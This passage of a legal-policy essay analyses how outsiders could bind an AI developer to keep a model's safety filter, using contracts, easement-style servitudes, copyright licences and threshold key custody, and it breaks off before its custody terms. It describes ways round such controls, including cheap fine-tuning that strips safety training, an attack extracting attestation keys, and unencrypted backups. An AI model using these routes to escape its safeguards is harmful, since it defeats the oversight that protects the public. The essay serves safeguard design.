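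An order not to release an unfiltered model is easier to obtain than an order to maintain the filter well, which would require a judge to supervise the engineering for years. Under the Restatement, an agreed payment does not rule out an injunction. The contract should still state that paying does not buy the right to remove the filter, or the company will argue that it could choose between keeping the filter and paying.

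The holder of the promise need not have signed the contract. If the company makes its promise to an investor, the contract can name the safety body as a third-party beneficiary, an outsider with a right to enforce it. The two signatories can usually change or cancel that right until one of three things happens:

- the safety body materially changes its position in justified reliance on the promise
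- it sues to enforce the promise
- it accepts the promise at the request of one of the signatories.

The contract should therefore require the safety body's consent to any change, and the safety body should sign an acceptance the same day. The contract must also omit the standard clause that denies outsiders any rights. Naming "the public" as the beneficiary would probably fail, because courts distinguish between people the parties meant to give rights to and people who would merely benefit.

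### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Unilever's 2000 merger agreement with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, is the best-known attempt to protect a company's principles by contract after a sale. It gave an independent board primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board. It also promised to keep funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity.

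The first lawsuit followed Ben & Jerry's decision in 2021 to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who could keep selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, but a federal judge in New York refused to suspend the sale because the board had not shown irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December. A developer could avoid its commitment in the same way, by selling its model to a buyer who never promised to keep the filter.

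In a second suit, filed in November 2024, the board accused Unilever of silencing its statements on Gaza and other subjects, and later of forcing out the chief executive. Unilever denied censorship and said he had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake. A new nine-year limit on directors' terms, applied to past service, removed the independent chair of Ben & Jerry's, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had gone by late January, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation joined the lawsuit against Magnum after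 the company stopped paying it. Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reports that Magnum said its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement".

The plaintiffs asked for an emergency order in April 2026, nearly four months after the directors' removal. Judge Kevin Castel refused it because of the delay, according to benjerry1 in *The Rolling Cone*, a newsletter that takes the plaintiffs' side. Unilever and Magnum argued that the independent directors had no right to bring many of their claims, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

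On 21 August, Castel largely agreed. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf. The directors can challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missed payments. Those disputes continue, with Magnum as the main defendant. The court has not decided whether the term limits broke the merger agreement.

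The independent board had real influence for two decades, and Unilever found it troublesome enough to fight. But the board was part of a subsidiary, so the owner could try to change the rules on who could serve. The example company's safety body should be a separate organisation that chooses its own members, signs the contract itself and has an express right to sue in its own name. It also needs its own money, because an owner can stop payments much faster than a court can order it to resume them.

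### The .org sale

A veto held by an outsider worked better in 2020. The Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit, runs the .org internet addresses that many charities use. In November 2019 its parent, the Internet Society, agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry operated .org under a contract with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names. Under that contract, a change of control required ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold.

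Charities and internet groups protested. Ethos offered to limit price rises for several years and to create a council with some veto powers. California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN as a charity in his state, urged it to refuse. ICANN's board refused on 30 April 2020, and the sale collapsed. The board objected to replacing a nonprofit with an owner that had to serve investors, and to the $360 million of debt the deal would put on the registry.

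ICANN had several advantages that the safety body would want. Nobody could complete the sale secretly, ICANN stood to receive none of the sale price, and the registry depended on its contract with ICANN to stay in business. Public pressure made refusal easier, and it is hard to know whether ICANN would have refused without it.

The same contract also shows the weakness of a promise between two parties. It once limited price rises for .org addresses to 10% a year. In June 2019, months before the sale, ICANN and the registry renewed the contract without that limit, although almost all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. The charities paying for the addresses had no contractual right to stop it.

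### Proposals for AI developers

The best-known proposal for a binding contract in AI concerns profits rather than safeguards. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues suggested that developers promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, with the share rising as profits grew relative to the world economy. Developers would owe this money when they made those profits, not when they broke the contract, so the penalty rule would not be the main obstacle.

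They also concluded that Delaware law would probably let directors sign such a clause. Companies may give to charity, and the business judgment rule protects directors who expect something in return, such as goodwill among staff and governments. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. They recognised that a company might evade the clause by moving profits to an affiliate. John Bridge argued in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* (2022) that the harder question is what a court could do if the developer refused to pay.

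The example company could adapt the idea by promising to give away all the extra profit from any model that fails the Filter Test. The payment would then grow with the financial incentive to remove the safeguard, so nobody would have to guess in advance whether removal was worth $2 billion or $20 billion. The contract would have to permit removal for a fee, because a payment for a forbidden act would look like a penalty. It would also have to define the extra profit, which the company's accountants would know far more about than the safety body.

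Later work has considered promises between developers. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes several ways for developers to stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities. In one, developers sign an agreement to pause. In another, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its evaluation.

A rival may be a better counterparty than a charity under the penalty rule. If $1.5 billion of the gain from removing the filter came from customers who left other developers, those developers could defend agreed damages of about that much as a forecast of their own losses. They would also watch the company closely. But an agreement between competitors not to sell a product may violate antitrust law, a risk that Alaga and Schuett discuss. Rivals who all wanted to sell unfiltered models could also release one another from the agreement. A shared auditor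 with no model to sell would be less tempted to release them, provided the developers could not dismiss it together.

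## Can a restriction stay attached to a model as an easement stays attached to land?

Neither a contract nor a charter veto binds someone who buys only the model. Land law handles a similar problem with servitudes, which are restrictions attached to an asset that bind later owners as well as the one who agreed to them. The servitude most like a safeguard is the conservation easement. A landowner gives a land trust (a nonprofit that protects land) or a public body a permanent right to forbid certain uses, such as building houses on a farm. The owner can still farm the land, or sell it with the restriction attached.

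### How the law made room for conservation easements

An ordinary easement, such as a right of way, benefits a neighbouring piece of land, but a land trust often owns nothing nearby. Courts traditionally doubted that a right benefiting no neighbouring land could pass to a new holder or bind a new owner of the restricted land. They also recognised only a few rights to stop an owner from doing something, such as blocking a neighbour's light.

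The Uniform Conservation Easement Act, a model statute from 1981, lists these objections and provides that none of them invalidates a conservation easement. In *The Uniform Conservation Easement Act*, a memoir, drafting committee member Burnett (2013) writes that the act had the narrow purpose of removing the common-law obstacles. Every state now has a conservation easement statute, and just over half follow the model. Under the model act, only a public body or a charity can hold an easement, but the deed can give another public body or charity a backup right to enforce it.

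Federal tax law adds stricter requirements for landowners who want an income tax deduction for donating an easement. The restriction must be perpetual, and under *Reg. 1.170A-14 Qualified Conservation Contributions*, the holder must be committed to the easement's purpose and have the resources to enforce it. According to a government memorandum in Tax Notes, only a court may end the easement, and only after an unexpected change in conditions makes it impossible or impractical to keep using the land for conservation.

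If a court ends the easement and the land sells, the holder is entitled to a share of the proceeds. In an example from Tax Notes (2022), an easement is worth $100,000 on land that would be worth $1 million without it, so the holder's share is 10%. If the land sold for $3 million, the holder would receive $300,000, which it would have to spend on similar conservation work. Courts have disagreed about whether this rule on proceeds is valid.

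The tax rules also discourage an agreed release. In *Carpenter v. Commissioner* (2012), the deeds let the owner and the holder end the easement by mutual written agreement. The Tax Court held that such an easement was not perpetual and denied the deduction (Melchiorre, 2020, *IRS Lists Charitable Contribution Cases*). The government in effect pays landowners to give up the power to negotiate a release, but the example company has no such incentive.

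### How well have easements held up?

Land trusts held easements over 20.2 million acres in 2020, up from 12.8 million in 2010, according to the Land Trust Alliance's *Gaining Ground*. Estimates that also include easements held by public bodies range from more than 22 million acres, in McGhee and Barringer's *Conservation Easements Redraw the Western Landscape*, to 40 million or more. The 22 million figure comes from the National Conservation Easement Database, which stopped updating its records in January 2025 for lack of funding.

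Few easements have ended, even in part. The trusts that replied to a Land Trust Alliance survey (2014) held 27,538 easements and had released 35 completely and 155 in part, less than 0.7% of the total. About half of the releases since 2006 followed condemnation, the government's power to take property for public use. Amendments were more common, at 2,093. The trusts classified 1,262 of the amendments made since 2006 and described only ten as mainly reducing restrictions. However, the trusts were assessing their own decisions, and most had relied on internal analysis to judge the effect on conservation. Many easements are also only a few decades old, too short a record to show whether they last in perpetuity.

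Rissman and Butsic surveyed 205 land trusts for *Land trust defense and enforcement of conserved areas* (2010) and found that 47% had faced at least one violation or legal challenge. Disputes costing more than $5,000 were much rarer, at about one for every 279 easements. Most of these involved later owners, who had not chosen the restriction. Among trusts that had faced a dispute, 27% would have considered going to court at least once with more money. One employee told the researchers that "often non-enforcement is the answer you come up with".

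Since 2013 land trusts have shared legal costs through Terrafirma, an insurance pool they own. By October 2025 it had paid over $9.2 million on more than 350 disputes and lost about 1% of its cases, according to the Land Trust Alliance's *2025 Trends Briefing* (2025). But claims rose from 1.9 per thousand insured parcels in 2013 to 16.7 in 2024, and the pool pays at most $500,000 per claim. It also rejects late claims. One trust with too few trained staff failed to notice extra houses on protected land, filed its claims two years late and had to pay for major litigation itself.

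The safety body would have a harder job than a land trust. A land trust can spot a prohibited house from the road, but a safety body couldn't tell from the outside that a developer had lowered a blocking threshold. Terrafirma's disputes have cost an average of about $26,000 each, and a developer with $2 billion at stake could spend more on one lawsuit than Terrafirma has spent in its history. Safety bodies could form a similar insurance pool, but there would be few of them to share the cost.

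### When the holder gives up the easement

In 1993 a Wyoming ranch owner gave Johnson County an easement, which the county promised to honour forever. Later owners, the Dowds, asked the county to release them from it, and in 2002 the county ended the easement. The county received nothing for the rights that passed to the Dowds, which had been worth an estimated $1.2 million in 1993, according to *Could Coalbed Methane Be the Death of Conservation Easements?*. The Dowds then began marketing the ranch as two lots.

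Robert Hicks, a local resident, sued. In *Hicks v. Dowd* (2007), the Wyoming Supreme Court held that he had no right to enforce the easement as a charitable trust, but it invited the state's attorney general to reconsider getting involved. The attorney general sued in 2008, and a 2010 settlement restored the easement with some changes. The public interest largely prevailed, but it took eight years, while an unfiltered model could have reached every customer who wanted one in the first week.

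*Bjork v. Draper*, an Illinois case, is more encouraging. In 1998 a couple gave a local land trust an easement that banned any structure on part of their property, according to LexPlug's *Bjork v. Draper*. The next owners, the Drapers, wanted a larger house, a circular driveway and new trees. Justice Schostok writes that the land trust let them amend the easement three times. Neighbours sued, as Illinois law allows nearby landowners to do. In 2008 an appeals court held that the deed's general amendment clause did not authorise changes that contradicted its specific bans. In 2010 the court upheld an order requiring the Drapers to remove part of the driveway and some trees, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Bjork v. Draper* (2010).

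The holder in *Bjork* had consented, but the restriction partly survived because the deed limited what the holder could agree to and someone else could sue. A safeguard needs the same two protections in case the developer and the holder agree to release it. Illinois law lets the owner and the holder amend an easement without anyone else's consent, as long as they don't materially harm its conservation purposes (Justia, *2023 Illinois Compiled Statutes*, 2023).

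### The case against permanent restrictions

The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Private Conservation Easements* (2009) raises concerns about the cost of tax subsidies, the lack of a public process when owners create easements, long-term stewardship, and whether protected land can adapt to a community's new needs. In *Perpetual Restrictions on Land and the Problem of the Future* (2002), the law professor Julia Mahoney objected more broadly to leaving later generations with restrictions that are expensive to undo. She doubted that people today can know what those generations will value or how the land will change.

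Defenders reply that development is often harder to reverse than a restriction, because a court can lift an easement from a meadow but nobody can easily turn a housing estate back into a meadow. Courts can also adapt a charitable purpose that has become impractical, and governments can take the land by eminent domain.

The argument about reversibility is even stronger for a filter than for land, since a developer can remove a filter next year but cannot recall an unfiltered model that customers have copied. Mahoney's argument is also stronger, because filters become outdated much faster than protected land does. The uniform act lets the parties choose a shorter term, and ten years with a review would probably suit a safeguard better than perpetuity.

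### Why courts resist servitudes on goods

Courts have long been reluctant to let restrictions on movable goods bind later owners, as servitudes on land do. Any restriction on model weights has to overcome that reluctance, because weights are a file of numbers and not land. An English judge suggested in *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858) that someone who buys a ship knowing of an existing hire contract may not use the ship in a way that defeats the contract. Later courts mostly read that idea narrowly. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher had printed a notice in a novel forbidding its sale for less than a dollar, and Macy's sold it for 89 cents. The US Supreme Court held that copyright gave the publisher no power to control the price of later sales.

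The court took the same view of patents in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold discounted printer cartridges to customers who agreed to use them once and not pass them on. Other companies collected the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. The court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, even though the customer had agreed to restrictions. Lexmark could still sue those customers for breach of contract, but it could not use patent law against the refillers.

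One explanation for this resistance is the effort it takes to find out about unusual rights. Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000), asked why the law recognises only a short list of property rights when people can write almost any contract they like. In their example, someone sells the right to use a watch on Mondays only. If the law treated that as a property right, everyone buying a watch would have to check whether someone else had the right to use it on Mondays. The two people who created the right would not have to do that work.

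Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman emphasized notice more in *Property, Contract, and Verification* (2002). They argued that the law regulates how buyers can verify rights more than it limits the number of rights. An unusual right can bind later owners if they can easily discover it, as they can with land by checking public records.

On that reasoning, the leading AI models are good candidates for servitudes. There are few of them, and a buyer's lawyers would spend weeks investigating before paying billions of dollars for one, so checking a public register would add almost nothing to the cost. The objection is stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download, since thousands of users will never read the terms.

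Molly Van Houweling's *The New Servitudes* (2008) compares land servitudes with the licence terms that accompany software and other digital works. She found that the old worries about notice, control by past owners and harm to outsiders also apply to these terms, including some with public-spirited aims. The worry about outsiders counts in favour of the filter, because its purpose is to protect them, but the worries about notice and control by past owners remain.

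### Copyright licences

A copyright owner can permit copying on conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen released free software for controlling model trains, on condition that anyone who passed it on credited the authors and described any changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files without doing so. A trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract, but a federal appeals court held that the terms were conditions of the licence, so copying that violated them could infringe copyright. This gave Jacobsen a better chance of an injunction. The parties settled in 2010.

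Some developers already attach similar terms to weights. The BigScience project released its BLOOM model in 2022 under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses and requires anyone who shares the model to pass those restrictions on.

A copyright licence that requires users to keep a model's safeguards has two weaknesses. First, copyright may not protect weights, because it covers human expression and an automated process sets the weights. No American court appears to have settled the question. If copyright doesn't apply, the licence is only a contract and does not bind someone who obtains a copy without agreeing to it. Second, the condition must concern something copyright controls. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a player who used forbidden software in an online game had broken the game's contract but had not infringed its copyright. A court might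 likewise treat switching off a filter as only a breach of contract, so the condition should restrict copying or distributing the weights without the filter.

The third weakness, which matters most for the example company, is that a licence restricts the people who receive it but not the company that grants it.

### Giving the outside holder a right in the weights

The company could fix that third weakness by transferring the weights to the safety body and taking back a licence to use them only with the filter. A buyer could then acquire only the restricted licence. But the safety body would own an asset worth billions of dollars and could sell it to someone who wanted to remove the filter. Investors would also hesitate to fund a developer that did not own its models.

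It would be safer for the company to give the safety body only the exclusive right to copy and distribute versions that fail the Filter Test, which is possible because American copyright law lets an owner divide its rights. If the company had registered the copyright, recording the transfer at the Copyright Office would put later buyers on notice. Joint ownership would be a mistake, because either owner can usually grant ordinary licences without the other's consent. This all depends on whether weights qualify for copyright.

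Trade secret law is a partial substitute because it can apply to a buyer who knows that the weights came from someone with a duty to limit their use. The company's contract with the safety body could create that duty, but the protection ends if the weights become public.

A security interest lets a lender seize and sell property if the borrower does not pay. The example company could give the safety body a security interest in the weights. A public filing would give buyers notice, and the interest would generally stay attached to the weights after a sale unless the safety body agreed otherwise. The filing lapses after five years unless the safety body renews it, and if the company moves to another state, a new filing is normally required within four months.

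But a security interest only secures a debt or some other obligation. If a court would enforce agreed damages of only $30 million, the company could pay that amount and free the weights from the security interest. The safety body would also have to conduct any sale in a commercially reasonable way, which might mean accepting the highest bid even if the buyer wanted an unfiltered model. Lenders would probably insist on being paid first. Whether any of these property rights would survive a bankruptcy is a separate question.

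### What a statute would have to provide

Because each substitute has gaps, a "safeguard easement" would need its own statute. It would have to declare the right valid although the weights are movable, the holder owns no related property and the buyer has promised nothing. It would also have to settle these points:

| | Conservation easement | Safeguard easement |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A public body or charity | A charity with technical staff and no financial tie to the developer |
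| Notice | Land records | A public register of restricted models, and a duty on sellers to disclose |
| Property covered | A surveyed parcel | The weights, every copy, and models derived from them |
| Inspection | Visits and aerial photographs | The right to run the Filter Test on every version in use |
| Backup enforcement | The attorney general, and in some states neighbours or a named body | A named private enforcer as well as the attorney general |
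| Early release | A court, if the owner took a tax deduction | A court, with no payment that the holder could keep |

A state statute might not be enough. Land stays in the state whose law created the easement, but a company can send model weights abroad, where a court might not recognise a right that exists only under that state's law. Federal patent and copyright law could also override some state restrictions on resale. An act of Congress would avoid that conflict and cover buyers throughout the country. However, the government could still take the easement by eminent domain, which is a serious weakness in a filter meant to stop unlawful seizures of power.

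Defining the property would be harder still. A register could identify a model by a digital fingerprint of its file, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. The statute would therefore have to cover modified models, which can be very cheap to make. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Unlike a restriction on land, which covers one parcel, a restriction on a model would also have to cover every copy, including stolen copies whose location nobody knows.

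The company could also avoid the restriction by training a replacement model. If the replacement cost $300 million and brought in $2 billion without the filter, the company would gain $1.7 billion and could leave the restricted model unused. The statute could treat a model trained on the old one's outputs as derived from it, though the safety body would struggle to prove where the training data came from. The statute could hardly cover a model built independently without becoming a general regulation of AI. The company would have to promise separately to keep the filter on its future models, and that promise would not bind a buyer who took only the old weights and built its own replacement.

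## Can outside keyholders enforce a safeguard?

Outside keyholders can enforce a safeguard without going to court, but only if the company has no other way to use the model. A company can breach a contract or charter and argue about it afterwards, but under a custody arrangement it cannot perform the forbidden act until several outsiders use their cryptographic keys. If the company sells the encrypted model, the buyer also needs those keys, even though it never agreed to keep the safeguard.

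### Keys, signatures and secure hardware

An encryption key is a secret number used to scramble or unscramble data. Someone who copies an encrypted file of weights can't use it without the key.

A signing key is a secret number that its holder uses to mark a file as approved. Anyone can check this mark, called a signature, with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. Phone makers use signatures to stop phones from running altered operating systems.

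A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it without revealing it. Its owner can configure it to work only when several people present their credentials.

### How a three-of-five scheme works

A threshold scheme is a cryptographic method in which a set number of keyholders must act together before anyone can use a key. Adi Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, but many parabolas pass through any two points.

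Suppose the key is the number 9 and any three of five keyholders should be able to recover it. (A real key can have 78 digits.) Whoever sets up the scheme picks two random numbers, say 4 and 3, and writes:

*f*(*x*) = 9 + 4*x* + 3*x*²

Each keyholder's share is the remainder when the formula's result is divided by 17. Keyholder 1 receives *f*(1), which is 16. The formula gives 29 for keyholder 2, so that share is 12. The five shares are 16, 12, 14, 5 and 2.

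The key is the value of the formula at zero. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it from their shares:

3 × 16 − 3 × 12 + 14 = 26, which leaves 9.

Keyholders 2, 3 and 4 use different multipliers and get the same answer:

6 × 12 − 8 × 14 + 3 × 5 = −25, which becomes 9 after adding 17 twice.

Two keyholders learn nothing about the key by combining their shares. Keyholders 1 and 2 can work out that the key is 12 plus the third share, but that share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the key could also be any of those numbers.

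The person who sets up the scheme sees the whole key, and any computer on which three keyholders combine their shares has a copy of it. The example company should therefore not set up the scheme or combine the shares on a machine it controls. An HSM under the keyholders' control can do both. In other methods, each keyholder produces part of a signature and nobody assembles the whole key.

Raising the threshold makes cheating harder but makes lost keys more dangerous. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of being willing to help the company cheat, and a 10% chance of being unable to act because of a lost key, illness or death. If these chances are independent, the risks are:

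| Keyholders needed | Chance that enough of them would cheat | Chance that too few of them can act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Keyholders would not really decide independently, since one offer of money or one frightening lawsuit could sway several of them at once. The best number of keyholders to require also depends on what the keys do. If the company needs the keys only to remove the filter, losing them leaves the filter in place, which does harm only if the filter turns out to be a mistake. But losing keys that the company needs to keep the model running shuts down its business. A company could sensibly require four keyholders to remove the filter and two for the routine renewals that keep the model running.

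### What the keys could control

| Act that needs the keys | How the company could evade the control | What happens if too many keys are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting the weights | Keep an unencrypted copy | The model stops |
| Changing a deployed filter | Run the weights on servers that don't check for signatures | The filter stays as it is |
| Reading the evidence of a change | Make the change on a machine that keeps no record | Nobody can read the record |

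Keyholders can't be present every time a server restarts, so control over decryption has to be partly automatic. A chip in each server can report which software the server is running. A hardware security module (HSM) then releases the decryption key only if the keyholders have signed that software. They have to act again only when the company wants to run new software.

When a deployed filter is changed, the keyholders would sign its settings, including the threshold for blocking a request and any customer exemption. Their signatures should expire after 90 days, as test passes do under the charter, so that a neglected filter loses its approval.

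Control over evidence is the weakest of the three, because it does not stop the company from removing the filter. The servers would record each change in an encrypted log, which the keyholders could open if they suspected a breach. The log would protect the company's secrets until then and still make a breach more likely to be discovered. If it raised the chance that a breach is discovered and the payment collected from one in four to three in four, the payment needed to deter a breach worth $2 billion to the company would fall from $8 billion to about $2.7 billion. The company would have to agree in advance to publication, or it could sue the keyholders for disclosing trade secrets.

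### No other copy and no other route

Outside keyholders can enforce a safeguard only if the company has no other usable copy of the model and no other way to run it. One unencrypted backup would let the company run the model without the keyholders. Such a backup is easy to store, since a model with a trillion parameters (its weights) takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

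Nobody can prove that such a drive does not exist. The best time to start custody is therefore before training, so that the weights never leave locked machines in readable form. If a company hands over the keys to a finished model, the keyholders have to trust the engineers who already had access to it. The company could also train a replacement, as it could to escape a servitude, unless the same controls cover its training computers.

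Work on weight security in 2025 and 2026 only partly meets this condition, mainly because most of it protects a developer from other people. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic described measures that included two-person approval for access to its weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. These help against a thief or a disloyal engineer, but a unanimous board can tell both approvers to say yes.

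Recent AI chips can keep a model encrypted while a server runs it and report which software is running. But the example company owns the servers. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which let someone with physical access to a server extract the secret keys used to sign such reports, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Chipmakers generally do not promise to prevent physical attacks.

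Some proposals for hardware-based governance aim to restrict the owner. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggested adding a secure processor to AI chips, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check that each use follows agreed rules. This design is closer to what the filter needs, but chipmakers would have to build it. As of late 2026, no leading developer appears to have given outsiders the only keys to its best model.

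### The internet's root key

Since 2010, outside keyholders have helped to protect the root key, a signing key for the domain name system, which turns internet names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Computers use the root key to check that the contents of the root zone, the directory at the top of the system, are genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that blocked the .org sale, is responsible for this key. Its affiliate PTI runs the day-to-day work, known as the IANA functions.

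HSMs at two secure sites, in California and Virginia, contain the root key. Each site has seven volunteers called cryptographic officers, three of whom must take part before staff can use the key. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and recovery requires five of these volunteers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to prove every year that they still have their shares. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names the current volunteers, who come from countries including Chile, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Zimbabwe. No volunteer may come from ICANN, PTI or Verisign, which also helps manage the root zone.

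The officers meet, usually four times a year, for ceremonies at which staff use the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer describes acting partly as a witness, checking serial numbers and the seals on tamper-evident bags. IANA broadcasts the ceremonies and publishes their scripts and logs, and an outside firm audits the process. Each signature on the root zone's keys may last at most 21 days, so the operator must keep returning to the officers.

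The officers have less control than this suggests. Each officer's smart card stays in a deposit box on the operator's premises, and the officer takes home only a metal key to the box. The written policy gives every card the same PIN, 11223344, so the cards' protection is almost entirely physical. Staff can drill the boxes open, and IANA (2020) told a workshop that they had already done so for two officers who resigned.

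Two failures tested the arrangement in early 2020. In one, the lock on a safe broke in February, the day before a ceremony. Kühne reports that opening the safe took about 20 hours of drilling over two days, and the ceremony took place a few days late.

The pandemic then stopped officers from travelling to the April ceremony. IANA drew up fallback plans, the last of which was a staff-only ceremony. One option was to use the officers' cards in their absence, either by collecting their metal keys or by drilling. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied for IANA that confidence also rested on openness and the outside audit.

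ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* states that ICANN had to revise its formal practice statement to permit these options. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that, in the end, four officers sent in their metal keys and staff acted for them. The staff signed enough keys to last nine months instead of three.

This was a reasonable response, since everyone involved wanted the internet to keep working and anybody could watch the broadcast. But it is a worrying precedent for the filter, because a company that can rewrite the rules in an emergency and has the cards in its own building can also decide what counts as an emergency. The example company's keyholders should keep their shares themselves, in places the company cannot enter. Spreading the shares around the world can make recovery harder, though. In its presentation,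 IANA called dispersal "your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat".

### When a court demands the keys

A keyholder's promise to the company is no defence to a valid court order. The best-known example is Lavabit, Ladar Levison's encrypted email service, which had more than 400,000 users. According to Judge Agee's opinion in *In re Under Seal* (2014), a court ordered Lavabit on 28 June 2013 to help the FBI collect data about one user's emails, such as when the user sent them and to whom, but not their contents. After a hearing in July, Levison let the FBI install a device to collect the data, but much of the traffic was unreadable without Lavabit's private keys. Lavabit had only five pairs of keys for all its users, so handing them over would expose everyone.

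The government obtained a warrant for the keys, and on 1 August the judge ordered Levison to produce them by the next afternoon. Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the keys in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The judge then imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day for contempt of court. Two days later, Levison handed over usable keys and closed the service.

The appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in April 2014. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* emphasises that the court did not decide whether the statute allowed the government to demand the keys, because Levison had not properly raised that argument before the trial judge. He had appeared at the first hearing without a lawyer, and his whole objection on this point was one sentence.

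A threshold scheme would have helped Levison, since an order against one person would have produced only one share. But a single judge can order three keyholders to act if they all live in the court's jurisdiction, so at most two of the five should live in any one country. This limit is especially important for this filter because the government demanding the keys might be the one planning a coup. Levison's resistance kept the FBI from collecting nearly six weeks of data, and even a delay of that length could help.

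Spreading the keyholders across countries can also expose them to conflicting orders. A court in Delaware might order a keyholder in Germany to sign a release that a German court had forbidden. American courts consider such conflicts but sometimes require compliance anyway, so the keyholder would have to disobey one of the courts. If the company's contract entitles it to the key shares, an American court could also order the company to collect them, so the contract should not include that right. A bankruptcy trustee might demand the keys as well.

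### Claims against keyholders

Keyholders who refuse to sign could be sued for breach of contract if the agreement required them to approve the change. If they sign when they should have refused, the safety body could sue them. A wrongful refusal might cost the company $2 billion, far more than the $10 million a wrongful release would cost the safety body. A keyholder worried about personal bankruptcy will therefore lean towards signing, unless the agreement limits liability for refusal.

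The agreement must also specify whom the keyholders serve. If they are the company's agents, they owe it loyalty and must generally follow its lawful instructions, and the company can usually revoke their authority. An escrow agent is a better model, because it owes duties to both sides under the terms of the escrow and can ask a court to decide between competing claims. But the company and the other side can usually agree to change an escrow, so the contract should also make the keyholders answerable to the trustees of the purpose trust. The trust's ban on payments for consent should cover keyholders too, since the company would need to bribe only three of them.

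### Software that nobody can change

All these problems arise because somebody can still use the keys, but some software has no keyholder. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. It mixes many users' cryptocurrency deposits to hide who sent money to whom. At first its developers could update the programs that held the deposits, but in 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that permanently removed that power.

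The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. Six users sued, and Judge Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not "property" that the Treasury could block, because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The programs kept working despite the sanctions, which the Treasury lifted in March 2025.

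The ruling interprets one sanctions statute, and Willett acknowledged that Congress might update it. The ruling also did not protect the developers from prosecution. A jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges. According to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*, the judge has set a retrial on those charges for April 2027 and has not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal.

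An unchangeable program could store the list of valid public keys and the rule that three of five keyholders must sign. Nobody could change that rule, even under a court order or for a bribe. But the model would still run on ordinary servers, whose owner could stop consulting the program. The company could not put the model itself beyond anyone's control, because it has to keep out people who haven't paid. And if the rule had a flaw, or four keyholders died in the same year, nobody could fix the problem.

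### Terms for a custody agreement

The example company, the keyholders and the trustees of its purpose trust could sign an agreement with these terms:

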